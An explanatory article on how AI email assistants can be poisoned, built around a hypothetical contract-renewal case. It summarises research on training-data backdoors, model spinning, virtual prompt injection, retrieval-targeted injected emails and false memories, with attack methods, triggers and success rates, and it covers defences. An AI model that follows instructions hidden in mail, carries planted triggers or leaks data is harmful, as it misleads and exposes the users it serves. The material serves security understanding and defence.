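# Poisoning of AI email assistants: altered tone, hidden security warnings, redirected messages and covert data leaks

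## What AI email assistants do and where attackers can reach them

An AI email assistant is software that uses a language model to draft, summarise, sort or send a user's email. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. It can condense forty messages into a paragraph or expand a one-line request into a courteous reply. These assistants became a standard part of office software during 2026. In November, Sood (2026) reported in *Google brings Gemini email summaries and writing tools to more Gmail users* that Google was extending thread summaries and a drafting tool called Help me write to all customers of Workspace, its office suite. Microsoft's equivalent, Copilot, works inside a system that takes in 90 billion emails a week, according to Spataro (2026) in *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite*.

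Poisoning an assistant means lastingly corrupting what it has learned or stored, or what it retrieves, in order to change its later behaviour. The mailbox can look normal, with messages arriving and replies going out, while the corruption shows only in the wording of a draft or in a line missing from a summary.

The example used throughout is an invented purchasing manager who has to renew a supply contract worth 400,000 in her firm's currency. The supplier emails new terms, several colleagues comment, and she relies on an assistant to summarise the thread, find last year's prices, draft her reply and send it once she approves. Microsoft already markets software for similar work. In November 2026 it announced Autopilot, an agent (software that carries out many-step tasks without a new instruction for each step), and one suggested use is supplier evaluation, where the agent plans backwards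 from the deadline, prepares meetings and checks progress with the people involved, according to Mynavi News' *Microsoft、指示を待たずに仕事を進めるAI「Autopilot」 仕組みと利用条件は？* (2026).

An attacker who poisons the manager's assistant could harm her in four ways. The assistant could write her drafts in a meeker or more hostile tone than she would have chosen, which could weaken her position in the negotiation. It could leave a genuine warning about the supplier's suspicious bank details out of a summary, make it sound less urgent or file it in the wrong folder (suppression). It could also insert a false warning or request into its output (fabrication). It could send her reply to an address the attacker chose. Finally, it could send her private ceiling price to a place the attacker can read (exfiltration).

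Security engineers classify such harms by the property they violate. Altered tone and hidden or invented warnings violate integrity, the requirement that nobody wrongly alters information. Exfiltration violates confidentiality, the requirement that nobody wrongly discloses information. Redirection often violates both, because the attacker changes the recipient and a stranger receives the text.

### One email, from arrival to action

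When the supplier's offer arrives on a Monday morning, the mail server's filters check it for spam and malware, as they would any message. Products differ in when the assistant processes it. Copilot can mark each incoming message as high, normal or low priority and give a reason (Microsoft, *Frequently asked questions about Copilot in Outlook*, 2026). Copilot Cowork, which carries out whole tasks, can start a task whenever an email arrives (Microsoft, *Copilot Cowork overview*, 2026). Users of Google's Gemini can schedule tasks, such as a recap of the week's mail at nine o'clock every Monday (Google, *Meet Tasks in Gemini*).

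Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, distinguish foreground execution, which starts when a user sends a message, from background execution, which starts on a timer. The manager can read the answer from a foreground run, ask questions and correct mistakes. She may see nothing from a background run unless it meets a condition she set earlier, such as something urgent arriving.

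Retrieval usually follows, in which the assistant searches mail and files and adds what it finds to the model's input. Google's *Gmail is entering the Gemini era* gives the example of a user who asks which plumber quoted for a bathroom the year before, and Gmail answers from the old message. The purchasing manager would ask for last year's unit price. When a user first sets up Autopilot, it goes through 30 days of the mail, meetings, chats and files that the user has permission to open, Mynavi News reports, though it sends and changes nothing at that stage. A message that the manager never opened can therefore enter the model's input weeks later.

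The software then assembles that input. Zhang and colleagues describe how persistent personal agents do this. These are always-on assistants, such as OpenClaw, that keep a memory across sessions and have access to the user's mail, calendar and files. The software combines part of the agent's saved state (a user profile, preferences, past tasks, standing instructions) with the user's message, the earlier conversation and whatever the agent's tools have returned. In the manager's case, the input might include a note that she likes short replies, her request for a summary, the supplier's offer and the colleagues' comments.

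From this, the model produces prose for the manager and requests, in a fixed format, for the surrounding software to take an action, such as filing or sending a message. The model cannot act on the mailbox directly. The software performs the action, either at once or after the manager approves it, and designers can add a check at this step.

A persistent agent adds one more step, because it may edit its own saved state as it works. Zhang and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which the saved state shapes the input, and the work done on that input may change the saved state. A sentence in the supplier's email can therefore remain in the saved state after the assistant finishes the task for which it read the email.

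### What the products allow

Summaries affect what the manager knows before she opens a message. Gmail places them at the top of a long thread, and its AI Inbox selects the messages and events that seem to need attention. AI Inbox reached paying Workspace customers in the United States in October (Mehta, *More Gmail users can now use Gemini to skim through work emails*, 2026). Google says the selection uses the people a user emails often, the contact list, and relationships that the software infers from the content of messages (BetaNews, *Google is giving Gmail and AI boost with new Gemini-powered features*, 2026). Because senders write that content, the ranking depends partly on text that outsiders control, although Google has not published how much weight that text carries.

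A Google representative told Fortune (2026) that when drafting emails, its software studies the user's earlier ones for writing style, greetings and sign-offs. In Google's internal data, 70% of enterprise users of Help me write took its suggestion. That figure covers Google Docs as well as Gmail and doesn't show how heavily people edited the text afterwards, so it is evidence that they rely on the tool but not that they accept its text blindly. Google's *Introducing Gemini Spark* (2026) suggests that users have the agent turn their last 50 emails into a stored style guide for every later draft. In Outlook, users choose a tone and length for each draft, and a coaching feature proposes changes to the tone of text they have written themselves.

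Sorting needs less of the manager's attention than drafting does. Copilot in Outlook can archive, delete or move messages, mark them as junk and create inbox rules when the user types a command. Microsoft requires confirmation only when an action affects more than five emails, which protects against sweeping mistakes but not against the misfiling of a single security warning. Rules carry a further risk because they keep acting on new mail after the conversation has ended. Shrivastava's *Copilot can now draft emails in Outlook, manage calendar with your prompts* reported that Microsoft began to release a set of Outlook features in April that find unanswered messages, draft follow-ups and create rules with less step-by-step direction, while showing their progress so that the user can intervene.

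The large suppliers generally require a person's approval before their assistants send email. According to Microsoft's documentation, Cowork users approve each action before it happens. Google built Gemini Spark to ask before it sends email or spends money. The company renamed Spark "Tasks" on 17 November and made it free in six countries, according to ENTER.CO's *Gemini Tasks ya hace diligencias por ti, pero Colombia quedó por fuera*. *Google could soon let Gemini handle your Gmail inbox for you* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that Google is developing similar task handling for Gmail itself, which also pauses before sending. Autopilot is looser because users choose which important operations need their confirmation. In all of these designs, approval comes only after the message is written, and the user cannot readily see the material the model used to write it.

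### Why incoming mail is an attack route

A conventional mail program keeps the body of a message separate from its own commands, so if the body contains a sentence that reads like a command, the program just displays it. A language model receives the developer's standing rules, the manager's request and the supplier's words as one sequence of text. Developers insert markers to show which part came from whom and train models to give the user's part more authority, but the markers are in the same sequence, and the model's tendency to follow them is learned and can fail.

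In indirect prompt injection, attackers place instructions in content the assistant reads, such as an email, and the assistant follows them as if they came from the user. Google uses the broader term "prompt injection" for any attempt to get an unintended or harmful response from an AI tool, including when someone shares malicious content that the user unknowingly brings into a prompt. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot that researchers disclosed in 2025, showed that an email could start a leak of private data this way.

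Email suits such attacks because it is open to strangers. As Zhang and colleagues point out, anyone who knows the manager's address can put text in front of her assistant without permission. The assistant's job is to read, remember and act on the facts, commitments and requests in her mail. A supplier's offer, for example, is full of instructions to do something by Friday. Software that ignored every instruction in incoming mail would be useless to her, so the model has to separate requests worth reporting from instructions it should not obey, using only the text.

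If Gemini detects malicious content in a message, it may leave that message out of a summary or decline to summarise at all, according to Google's help page. Google also claims to have filters against injected instructions for Tasks, but ENTER.CO treats this as a corporate promise not yet proved in practice. Copilot in Outlook cannot open messages encrypted with S/MIME, a standard for encrypting and signing email, so it cannot follow instructions written in them.

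### What counts as poisoning

By the definition above, poisoning requires an attacker who intends to change the assistant's behaviour and a corruption that outlasts the task that introduced it. This excludes ordinary model error, which has no attacker, and one-off prompt injection, whose effect ends with the task. In an account takeover, the intruder logs in as the manager, perhaps with a stolen password, and can send mail or add forwarding rules without touching the assistant. Phishing works only if the human reader believes the deceptive text. Real incidents can combine these. An intruder might plant a false memory in the assistant before leaving the account, and a single email might contain one deception aimed at the manager and another aimed at her assistant.

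An AI email assistant can write a false summary by accident. For example, a supplier's offer might raise the price by 4% from March while the assistant reports no change. If nobody planned this and nothing remains in storage, it is a model error, and a second request may well give the right figure. But the manager sees a fluent summary with a false statement in it, as she would after an attack, so she cannot tell from the output alone which has happened.

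Suppose the offer contains hidden instructions, and the assistant follows them by leaving the price rise out of one summary. This is indirect prompt injection, but it is not poisoning if the effect stops there. However, the message is still in the mailbox. If the assistant retrieves it and follows the same instructions each time the manager asks about the contract, the attacker has corrupted what the assistant retrieves. This is poisoning because the effect lasts, even though the technique is the same.

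Memory poisoning causes an assistant to store a false fact or preference that shapes later sessions. In the clearest case, an email causes the assistant to record that a manager likes to renew with existing suppliers and does not want competing quotes. She deletes the email that afternoon, but four months later the assistant drafts a renewal plan without competing quotes and cites the false preference as the reason. Zhang and colleagues count such an attack as successful only if the agent stores the falsehood, the user does not notice at the time, and the stored item later changes what the agent does. They achieved this in most of their tests.

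Mainstream products can now store a preference of this kind. Copilot Workspaces, shared spaces for a team's continuing work, can save working preferences and recurring instructions, a feature that Microsoft (2026) released to early-access customers in November. Copilot can also list what it has saved, so a careful user can find a false entry. If the assistant had stored the same preference after misreading an innocent email, the harm to the manager would be the same, but it would be a lasting error rather than poisoning because no attacker was involved.

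### Who can corrupt what

The outside sender is not the only person who could do this. The model and the mailbox may come from different companies. Spataro explains that Copilot routes work among several laboratories' models, and that users can also pick one from OpenAI or Anthropic. Anyone who can influence a model's training can attempt training-data poisoning, which means planting examples in the data it learns from. One possible result is a backdoor, a trained behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. The trigger may be a word, a name, a topic or a situation, and researchers have deliberately built backdoors into models to study them. If the trigger were the supplier's name, the backdoor could affect the firm's negotiations with that supplier and leave all its others untouched.

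Add-ons bring in more suppliers. Cowork accepts plugins from Microsoft's app store that add skills and connections to outside data. Gemini accepts skills, which are files of written instructions that a user uploads or picks from a gallery. Google also offers links to more than 50 third-party apps, all off until the user enables them. Insiders can also reach the assistants, since an administrator can deploy a Cowork plugin to everyone in the organisation, and colleagues can tag someone's Autopilot in a Teams chat to ask it for information or work.

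The table shows which parts of an assistant an attacker in each position can affect through poisoning. "Model supplier" includes anyone who has compromised that supplier's data or staff.

| Attacker's position | What the assistant has learned | What it has stored | What it retrieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model supplier | Directly, through training data and backdoors | Indirectly, if the model writes false memories | Indirectly, if the model searches selectively |
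| Add-on supplier | Not normally, unless the add-on contains its own model | Skill instructions; memories written after reading the add-on's output | Data that the add-on returns |
| Outside sender | Not normally, unless the text enters training data | Memories and preferences, through indirect prompt injection | Emails and attachments they have sent |
| Insider | Only if the organisation trains or adapts its own model | Shared instructions, workspace memory, plugins deployed by an administrator | Internal mail, chats and shared files |

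An outside sender is in the weakest position but needs the fewest resources. In Zhang and colleagues' threat model, this attacker gets one attempt and no feedback, and does not know which model will process the email, when, or whether it will do so in the foreground or background. The attacker can still rehearse on their own agent, because most such agents share the same basic design. A model supplier reaches far more users but has little control over who encounters the backdoor and when. Copilot's automatic routing reduces that control further, since a corrupted model would affect only the requests routed to it.

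These positions also overlap in daily work. When a colleague forwards the supplier's offer to the purchasing manager, an outsider's text arrives as internal mail, and a filter that treats colleagues as trustworthy may let it through.

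## Poisoned training data and hidden model behaviour

Attackers could corrupt what email software learns long before it contained a language model. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) showed how to do this to SpamBayes, a free spam filter with over 700,000 downloads. The attack changed the filter itself so that it removed legitimate mail, whereas most earlier attacks disguised spam to get it into the inbox.

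SpamBayes learns from emails labelled as spam or legitimate. It gives each word $w$ a raw score:

$$\text{score}(w) = \frac{s(w)}{s(w) + h(w)}$$

Here $s(w)$ is the share of spam in the training set that contains the word, and $h(w)$ is the share of legitimate mail that contains it. The score ranges from 0, for a word that has appeared only in legitimate mail, to 1, for a word that has appeared only in spam. The filter moves the scores of rare words towards a preset value, then combines the scores of up to 150 of the most informative words into one score for the message. By default it accepts messages that score up to 0.15, treats those above 0.9 as spam and marks the rest as unsure.

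The attacker sends spam that contains ordinary business words. When the victim's organisation retrains the filter on the mail it has received, the attack emails count as spam, and every word in them becomes more suspect. For example, a supplier's name might appear in 20 of 5,000 legitimate training emails and in none of 5,000 spam emails, which gives it a raw spam score of 0. After 101 attack emails that contain the name are added, the score is 0.83. The attack emails really are spam, so checking the labels would not reveal the problem.

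Nelson and colleagues tested the attack on a public collection of emails based on the archive of the energy company Enron. An attacker who knew nothing about the victim could fill emails with 90,000 common words from Usenet, a network of discussion groups. When these emails made up 1% of a 10,000-message training set, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate messages. The 1% figure understates how much text the attacker had to send, because each email was so long. At 2% of the messages, the attack emails contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail.

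An attacker who can guess the contents of a particular future message needs far fewer words. Nelson and colleagues give the example of a contractor who wants to keep competing bids from reaching a customer. The attack would send those bids to the customer's spam folder. In their test, the attacker guessed 30% of the words in the target message, and the researchers added 300 attack emails to a 5,000-message inbox. This changed the filter's classification of 60% of the targets. (They describe 300 emails as 16% of the inbox, but it is 6%.) They tried only 20 targets, so the 60% is a rough figure.

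They also tested a defence that trains the filter with and without each new email and rejects any email that makes the filter noticeably worse. In a small trial, this caught every email in the word-list attack and flagged no ordinary spam. It failed against the attack on a chosen message because that message had not yet arrived and so was not in the test set. Language models have the same problem, since a poison that affects one supplier barely changes the results of general tests.

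### Model spinning

A summary is harder to judge than a spam filter's decision because a text can have many acceptable summaries. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov exploited this in *Spinning Language Models* (2021). In an attack they call model spinning, they trained models to produce plausible summaries that lean towards a sentiment chosen by the attacker when a trigger, such as a company's name, appears in the input.

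The attacker starts with an ordinary summarising model and its training set of articles and human-written summaries. The attacker then copies each article and its summary, replacing a name in both with the trigger. The copied summaries are not slanted, so the attacker does not have to write thousands of biased examples. The slant comes from a ready-made sentiment classifier, which scores the summariser's output during training.

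The two models were hard to connect because a sentiment classifier takes words as input, but during training a summariser produces a probability for every word in its vocabulary at each position. Picking the most likely word would break the chain of calculations that training uses to trace an error back to its source. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov instead gave the classifier "pseudo-words", each a blend of all the possible words weighted by their probabilities. The sentiment error can then pass back through the classifier, which stays fixed, and adjust the summariser. As a result, the summariser learns to favour certain words among those that suit the context, rather than simply inserting a stock phrase.

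Training minimises a combined error, $\ell$:

$$\ell = \alpha L_t(x,y) + (1-\alpha) L_m(x^*,z) + \frac{1}{c}\Big[\alpha L_t(x^*,\tilde{y}) + (1-\alpha) L_m(x,\bar{z})\Big]$$

- $L_t$ is the error on the main task, summarising, and $L_m$ is the error on the attacker's task, producing the right sentiment.
- $x$ is an ordinary article and $y$ is its human-written summary.
- $x^*$ is the copy that contains the trigger, and $\tilde{y}$ is the summary with the trigger swapped in.
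- $z$ is the sentiment the attacker wants, and $\bar{z}$ is the opposite sentiment.
- $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between accuracy and sentiment.
- $c$ reduces the weight of the terms in brackets. It was 4 in the summarising experiments.

The term $L_t(x,y)$ keeps ordinary summaries accurate, and $L_m(x^*,z)$ produces the spin when the trigger is present. Inside the brackets, $L_t(x^*,\tilde{y})$ keeps the spun summaries close to human-written ones, while $L_m(x,\bar{z})$ prevents spin in summaries of articles without the trigger.

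In the main experiment, the researchers spun a model with 140 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on BBC news articles. They measured accuracy with ROUGE-1, which scores the word overlap between a summary and a human-written one. The clean model scored 41.7, while the spun model scored 41.9 on articles without the trigger and 40.2 on articles with it. The share of summaries that a classifier rated positive rose from 41.2% to 65.3% when the trigger was present, and was 40.3% when it was not. About a third of the triggered summaries were still not rated positive, partly because some news is too grim for a summary to be both coherent and positive.

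The effect varied by dataset. The share of positive summaries rose from 52.3% to 75.8% on a set of short dialogues, the dataset most like an email thread, but by only 2.5 percentage points on a large collection from 38 news publishers.

ROUGE does not measure truthfulness, so a good score is weak evidence that a summary is faithful. One test article was about a Scottish district that had lost its mines. The clean model described the area as home to some of the last remaining miners' communities, while the positively spun model described "a strong sense of optimism about the future". The spun summary got the higher ROUGE-1 score, 37.3 against 32.1, so a firm that relied on this measure to test a summariser would have preferred the corrupted output for that article.

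### Slanted answers from 52 examples

Model spinning requires control of the training process. In *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023) achieved a similar slant by changing only the training data. They targeted instruction tuning, in which developers train a model on example requests and good answers so that it behaves as an assistant.

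The attacker chooses a topic and a hidden instruction, such as one to describe a certain politician negatively. The attacker collects varied requests about the topic, has a language model answer each one with the instruction attached, then deletes the instruction and keeps the request and its slanted answer. A model trained on enough of these pairs answers requests on the topic as if they included the instruction. Yan and colleagues call this Virtual Prompt Injection because the instruction is absent when people use the model. Indirect prompt injection leaves text that an investigator could find in the assistant's input, but a log of a virtual injection would contain an ordinary request and a biased reply.

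Researchers poisoned the training data of Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter assistant trained on 52,000 examples. Replacing 52 of these, or 0.1%, raised the share of negative answers about Joe Biden from 0% to 40%. The share was 26% with 26 poisoned examples and 44.5% with 520. Poisoning more examples made no further difference, probably because some questions were about plain facts, which leave little room for opinion.

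The same 520 examples had different effects on other topics. Negative answers about OpenAI rose from 6% to 72%, but those about abortion rose only from 10% to 32%. Yan and colleagues suspect that a model's attitude is easier to override when its earlier training contained little text about the subject. If they are right, a small supplier that few people have written about would be an easier target than a famous company.

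The slant lowered the quality of the model's answers about Biden enough for a targeted test to detect. GPT-4, acting as a judge, rated the poisoned model's answers on that topic 5.3 out of 10, down from 7.3, while its rating for general requests barely moved, from 5.1 to 5.0. The researchers read the answers themselves and found the bias hard to identify without consulting outside sources. All of the sentiment figures come from ratings by ChatGPT, so they measure the change in the text's tone, not its effect on readers.

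### The 250-document study

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether larger models are harder to poison during pretraining. This is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast collection of mostly public text. Researchers had usually described poisoning as a percentage of the training data, which implies that an attacker would have to plant more text to poison a larger model, because larger models train on more.

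The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. In the main comparison, the smallest models trained on about 12 billion tokens (words or fragments of words) and the largest on about 260 billion. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, then had a trigger phrase and random tokens. The backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish after the phrase and behave normally otherwise.

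They measured gibberish by perplexity, which is high when a text is improbable. An increase of 50 marks a visible breakdown, and with 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 in models of every size. No model broke down with 100 documents. For the largest model, 250 documents amounted to 0.00016% of the training tokens. The researchers then continued training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model so that a trigger would switch its output from English to German. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data.

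These results undercut the idea that a very large training set dilutes a small amount of poisoned data until it has no effect, but they do not show that 250 documents would be enough to tamper subtly with email. A model that produces gibberish only has to link it to a phrase, and the gibberish looks much the same whatever text comes before it. To hide a warning about bank details, a model would have to recognise the warning in any wording, leave it out, report the rest of the thread correctly, and do all this only for the chosen supplier. Souly and colleagues leave open whether complex behaviour needs more examples. The results of Yan and colleagues suggest that the number varies with the task. Inserting a set line into code began to work at about 260 poisoned examples, whereas 26 shifted sentiment.

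The pretraining experiments also stopped before the instruction tuning and safety training that developers give a model before releasing it as an assistant. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive these stages, and they state that they have not demonstrated a complete attack. Anthropic's account of the study describes the backdoors as simple and their effects as low-stakes, and notes that earlier researchers had found it harder to plant more complex behaviour, such as bypassing safety guardrails. It adds that an attacker's main difficulty has always been getting documents into a developer's training set, rather than the number of documents needed.

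### Pretraining, company mail and third-party models

Pretraining is open to the widest range of attackers, since anyone can publish text on the web. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text. But the attacker must choose the trigger before the assistant exists, cannot know which pages the developer will keep, and needs the behaviour to last through all later training. Poisoning this stage would be a slow and unreliable way to affect one firm's contract renewal. It suits a trigger that many people will use, such as the name of a large company.

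A firm might instead fine-tune a model on its own mail, training it further on this smaller, specialised dataset so that drafts match the house style. A large archive would give little protection against poisoned emails. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on how well a given number of poisoned examples worked. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service.

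None of these experiments used company mail, however, and an outside sender would face an obstacle that the SpamBayes attackers did not. Their emails received the label they wanted when the spam filter was trained. A drafting model learns from pairs of incoming emails and replies, and an outsider writes only the incoming emails. If the purchasing manager replies sensibly to a malicious supplier, the model learns to reply sensibly. To plant bad replies, the attacker would probably need an insider, a stolen account or a contractor who prepares the examples. Souly and colleagues mention contractors as a possible route but say that researchers have studied its feasibility less. The obstacle is smaller if the firm trains a model on the raw text of whole threads, because the model then also learns to continue the outsider's sentences.

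The supplier of a finished model has the most control. A dishonest supplier could train the model directly on the spinning objective, and the customer would never see the training data. Yan and colleagues point out that such a supplier would have a reason to build the slant into the model rather than add a hidden instruction to each request, because a leak or a log review could expose the instruction.

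Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov compared these points of attack using the news summariser and a positive spin. In each case, the victim trained the model on summarising data after the attacker had acted. The clean model scored 41.7 on ROUGE-1, and 41.2% of its summaries were positive.

| What the attacker corrupted | ROUGE-1 with the trigger | Positive summaries with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| The victim's fine-tuning data | 40.6 | 53.7% |
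| A pretrained model that the victim then taught to summarise | 38.1 | 47.6% |
| A finished summariser that the victim then trained further | 41.4 | 44.8% |

Poisoned data had the strongest effect but also required the most material. The researchers added 79,960 poisoned pairs to 204,045 clean ones, so more than a quarter of the victim's data was poisoned. The low figure for the finished summariser applies only to a customer who retrains it on clean data. A firm that used the spun model as delivered would get the full effect of about 24 percentage points.

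### Whether cleaning or retraining removes the behaviour

That drop, from 24 percentage points to less than 4, supports a common objection to this research, which is that planted behaviour should fade because developers clean their data and keep training their models. Souly and colleagues also found some support for this. When they trained the language-switching model on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, the backdoor gradually weakened. How fast it weakened depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the training data, but they had only three cases and did not draw a general rule from them.

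Other experiments were less reassuring. According to Halloran and Bhatt's *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026), Hubinger and colleagues found in 2024 that backdoors can persist through safety training. Souly and colleagues consider the evidence inconclusive, noting that Hubinger's team found backdoors more persistent in larger models but had not planted them during pretraining. Another team did plant gibberish backdoors during pretraining, and these survived two kinds of later training, though the models had at most 7 billion parameters. None of these studies followed a subtle change to email from pretraining to a finished assistant, so the objection remains untested in the purchasing manager's case.

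Cleaning the data before training has worked better than correcting the model afterwards. Yan and colleagues had ChatGPT rate the quality of each training example and discarded the poor ones. This removed most of the poison in most settings, because a slanted answer fits its request badly once the hidden instruction is removed. Negative answers about Biden and OpenAI fell to about the level of a clean model, but the method worked less well for abortion, where even clean answers vary in tone. Asking the poisoned Alpaca model to avoid bias had almost no effect. The same request worked better on a poisoned version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, reducing negative answers about Biden from 29% to 12%, although the rate for a clean model was only 0.5%.

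Halloran and Bhatt rewrite every example before training instead of filtering out suspect ones. For each example, their software finds the most similar texts in a harmless collection and gives them to a language model, along with the example and a safety instruction. The model writes a new version, and the developer trains only on the new versions. They prove, under their assumptions, that including the harmless texts makes a harmless rewrite more likely than using the instruction alone, though the proof does not quantify the increase.

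They tested the method against five backdoor attacks on four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded 74.6% of the time on average. Rewriting with harmless texts reduced this to 30.7%, and rewriting with the instruction alone to 40.2%. A method that changes the training process to disrupt backdoors left the rate at 68.6%, and one that filters the finished model's output word by word left it at 49.0%. In a timing test, the best rewriting method added 38.5% to the total running time, so the extra time is not a serious barrier for a small dataset.

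Even in the best result, nearly a third of the attacks still worked, and on the most vulnerable model 44.6% did. An attack counted as successful in these tests if a trigger made the model comply with a harmful request that it should have refused. Such a request is visibly harmful, so a rewriter can find and replace the offending text. But a summary that omits a security warning contains nothing harmful to replace, and nothing in the method would make the rewriter restore the warning. Rewriting might remove a hostile tone from example replies, but Halloran and Bhatt did not test this. It could also remove the house style that a firm wanted its model to learn from company mail.

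A customer who cannot inspect the training data can still test the finished model. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's detector inserts candidate names into a set of test articles, compares the model's outputs with and without each name, and flags any name that has an unusually large effect. From 40 company names, it correctly identified the trigger in three spun models. The purchasing manager's firm already has a suitable list of names in its supplier database. However, the detector would miss a trigger that is not on the list, such as any email reporting a change of bank details.

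## Hidden instructions in email and false memories in the assistant

An attacker who cannot reach a model's training data can still email the person who uses the model. Suppose that in March a supplier sends a company's purchasing manager a new price list. The email also contains text meant for her AI assistant, which she is unlikely to notice, claiming that she accepts annual price rises of up to 5% from this supplier without negotiating. If the assistant stores that claim as a memory and she asks it in June to draft her reply to the renewal offer, the draft could accept a 5% rise, or 20,000 on a contract worth 400,000.

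Whether the March email affects the June draft depends on how the assistant handles the email's text. The assistant may read the email once and keep nothing, find it again in a search in June, or save the claim in its memory, where the claim remains even if the email is deleted.

### A message read once

The supplier's text enters the model's input when the manager asks for a summary of the thread. The attack works only if the model then treats the hidden text as an instruction or as a fact about her. If the model instead reports it as something the supplier wrote, it has handled the text correctly and alerted her to it. The possible damage depends on what the software lets the assistant do during the task. If the assistant can only write a summary, the attacker can change only its wording, but if it can also search and send mail, the same email could trigger a search or an outgoing message.

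Public web pages are easier to survey for such text than private mailboxes. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl for 3,963 phrases typical of injected instructions. They added results from two search engines that index internet-connected servers, then reviewed the matches to remove tutorials, news articles and other harmless uses of the phrases. This left 15,387 injected instructions on 11,722 pages. Of those pages, 9,676 came from the crawl, or about eight per million addresses.

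| Aim of the instruction | Number found |
|---|---|
| Disrupt or degrade the AI system | 8,894 |
| Protect personal data or copyright | 4,093 |
| Detect AI bots | 3,096 |
| Override the task, with no clear purpose | 2,632 |
| Improve the reputation of a product, source or person | 1,521 |
| Steal data | 13 |

The counts add up to more than the total because some instructions had several aims. The largest group was meant to spoil the model's output, and the most common wording was a request to return random numbers. The researchers class the next two aims, protecting data and detecting bots, as defensive. Site operators had written about 81% of the instructions in the crawl, and the main targets were programs that copy web pages in bulk.

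A dishonest supplier's motive is closest to those in the reputation group, which includes 1,040 instructions that promoted content or products and 502 that demanded positive reviews. Only 13 instructions tried to steal data, of which nine asked for the developer's standing rules and four for other secrets.

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether models obey these instructions. They had 13 models summarise 100 of the pages in four formats, for 5,200 runs in total. Models followed the injected instruction in 3.9% of runs on plain text and 1.1% of runs on HTML, the code that describes a page's layout. The rate was highest, at 8%, for small models reading plain text. One likely reason for the lower rate on HTML is that it shows the model that a passage is hidden, whereas in plain text the passage looks like the rest of the page. An email assistant that strips the formatting from messages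 before passing them to the model would remove the same clue. In six runs, the model pointed out the malicious instruction but still followed it.

These figures are a poor guide to the risk from email. The search looked for known phrases, so it missed instructions in unfamiliar wording and most of those in other languages. Khodayari and colleagues call their count a lower bound. Models also rarely followed the instructions partly because of the kind of text the search found. 54 templates accounted for 95% of the instructions, and nearly all of them bluntly told the model to drop its task and do something else. An attacker who writes to one firm can adapt the message to its business.

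Injected instructions can also remain in place for a long time. Of the affected pages that had an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injected instruction at that time. A planted email can also stay in a mailbox, but it doesn't affect a later task unless the assistant finds it again.

### A message that retrieval keeps bringing back

Many assistants search by meaning rather than by exact words. An embedding model converts each email into a long list of numbers, arranged so that texts on similar subjects have similar lists. It converts the user's question in the same way. The software then scores each email by its similarity to the question:

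$$\text{sim}(q,e) = \frac{q \cdot e}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert e \rVert}$$

Here $q$ is the list for the question and $e$ is the list for the email. A score of 1 means the two lists point in the same direction, and a score near 0 means they have little in common. The software passes only the highest-scoring emails to the model. If it passes five, a planted email has to outscore all but four of the genuine ones to reach the model.

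Most earlier experiments skipped retrieval by putting the malicious text straight into the model's input. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested retrieval on 11 public collections of 26,000 to 8.8 million documents. For each of 100 questions per collection, they planted one malicious text and checked whether it reached the top five results. Text that contained only the attacker's instructions never did.

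Adding a few words chosen to raise the similarity score changed the result. In seven of the collections, adding five to ten tokens put the planted text in the top five almost every time. In two harder collections, about 15 tokens typically did so for more than 80% of questions. The size of the collection made no visible difference, and competition from genuine documents mattered more. In the largest collection, the fifth-best genuine document had an average similarity to the question of 0.82 when the attack failed and 0.75 when it succeeded.

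A second experiment suggests that the purchasing manager would not be much safer asking about a supplier with whom she has exchanged hundreds of emails than asking about a new one. Chang and colleagues took one user's mailbox from the Enron archive, generated ten questions that this person might ask about recurring subjects, and planted one malicious email for each question. The assistant, which ran on GPT-4o or the smaller GPT-4o mini, could search the mail, look up contacts, send messages and run code. The planted emails reached the top five in 98% to 100% of cases, although the mailbox held many genuine emails on the same subjects.

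What the assistant did next varied widely. These are the results for a single assistant running on GPT-4o, with a range because the researchers tried two versions of the added words:

| What the planted email was meant to cause | Share of runs in which it worked |
|---|---|
| A phishing link sent to every contact | 92–98% |
| A phishing link in an email that the assistant was sending | 66–84% |
| An answer dictated by the attacker | 2–16% |
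| A malicious program run on the user's computer | 2–4% |

Of these, the dictated answer most resembles a false statement in the manager's draft, and it rarely worked. Running a malicious program worked far more often, in 72% to 80% of runs, when the researchers divided the assistant's work among several cooperating agents. Chang and colleagues suggest that the agent that ran the code trusted a request from another agent and never saw the email behind it. A high retrieval rate therefore gives the attacker an opportunity, but the attack's success rate depends on the model, the action and how the developer arranged the software.

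The attacker also needed to know, or guess, what the user would ask and which embedding model the assistant used. Words chosen for one embedding model often worked less well on another. In one pairing, the planted text reached the top five search results only 10% of the time. The researchers tested only embedding search, and they acknowledge that adding keyword search, or reordering the results with a second model, might weaken the attack. GPT-4o is also an old model by 2026 standards.

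A real supplier may not need any of this preparation, because its emails are already about the contract. Chang and colleagues tried a cruder attack email that only repeated the user's question, and with GPT-4o it reached the top five every time in three of the four single-assistant tests. The manager can easily stop this kind of attack by deleting the March email. Once the search index drops it too, the assistant can no longer retrieve it.

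### A false entry in memory

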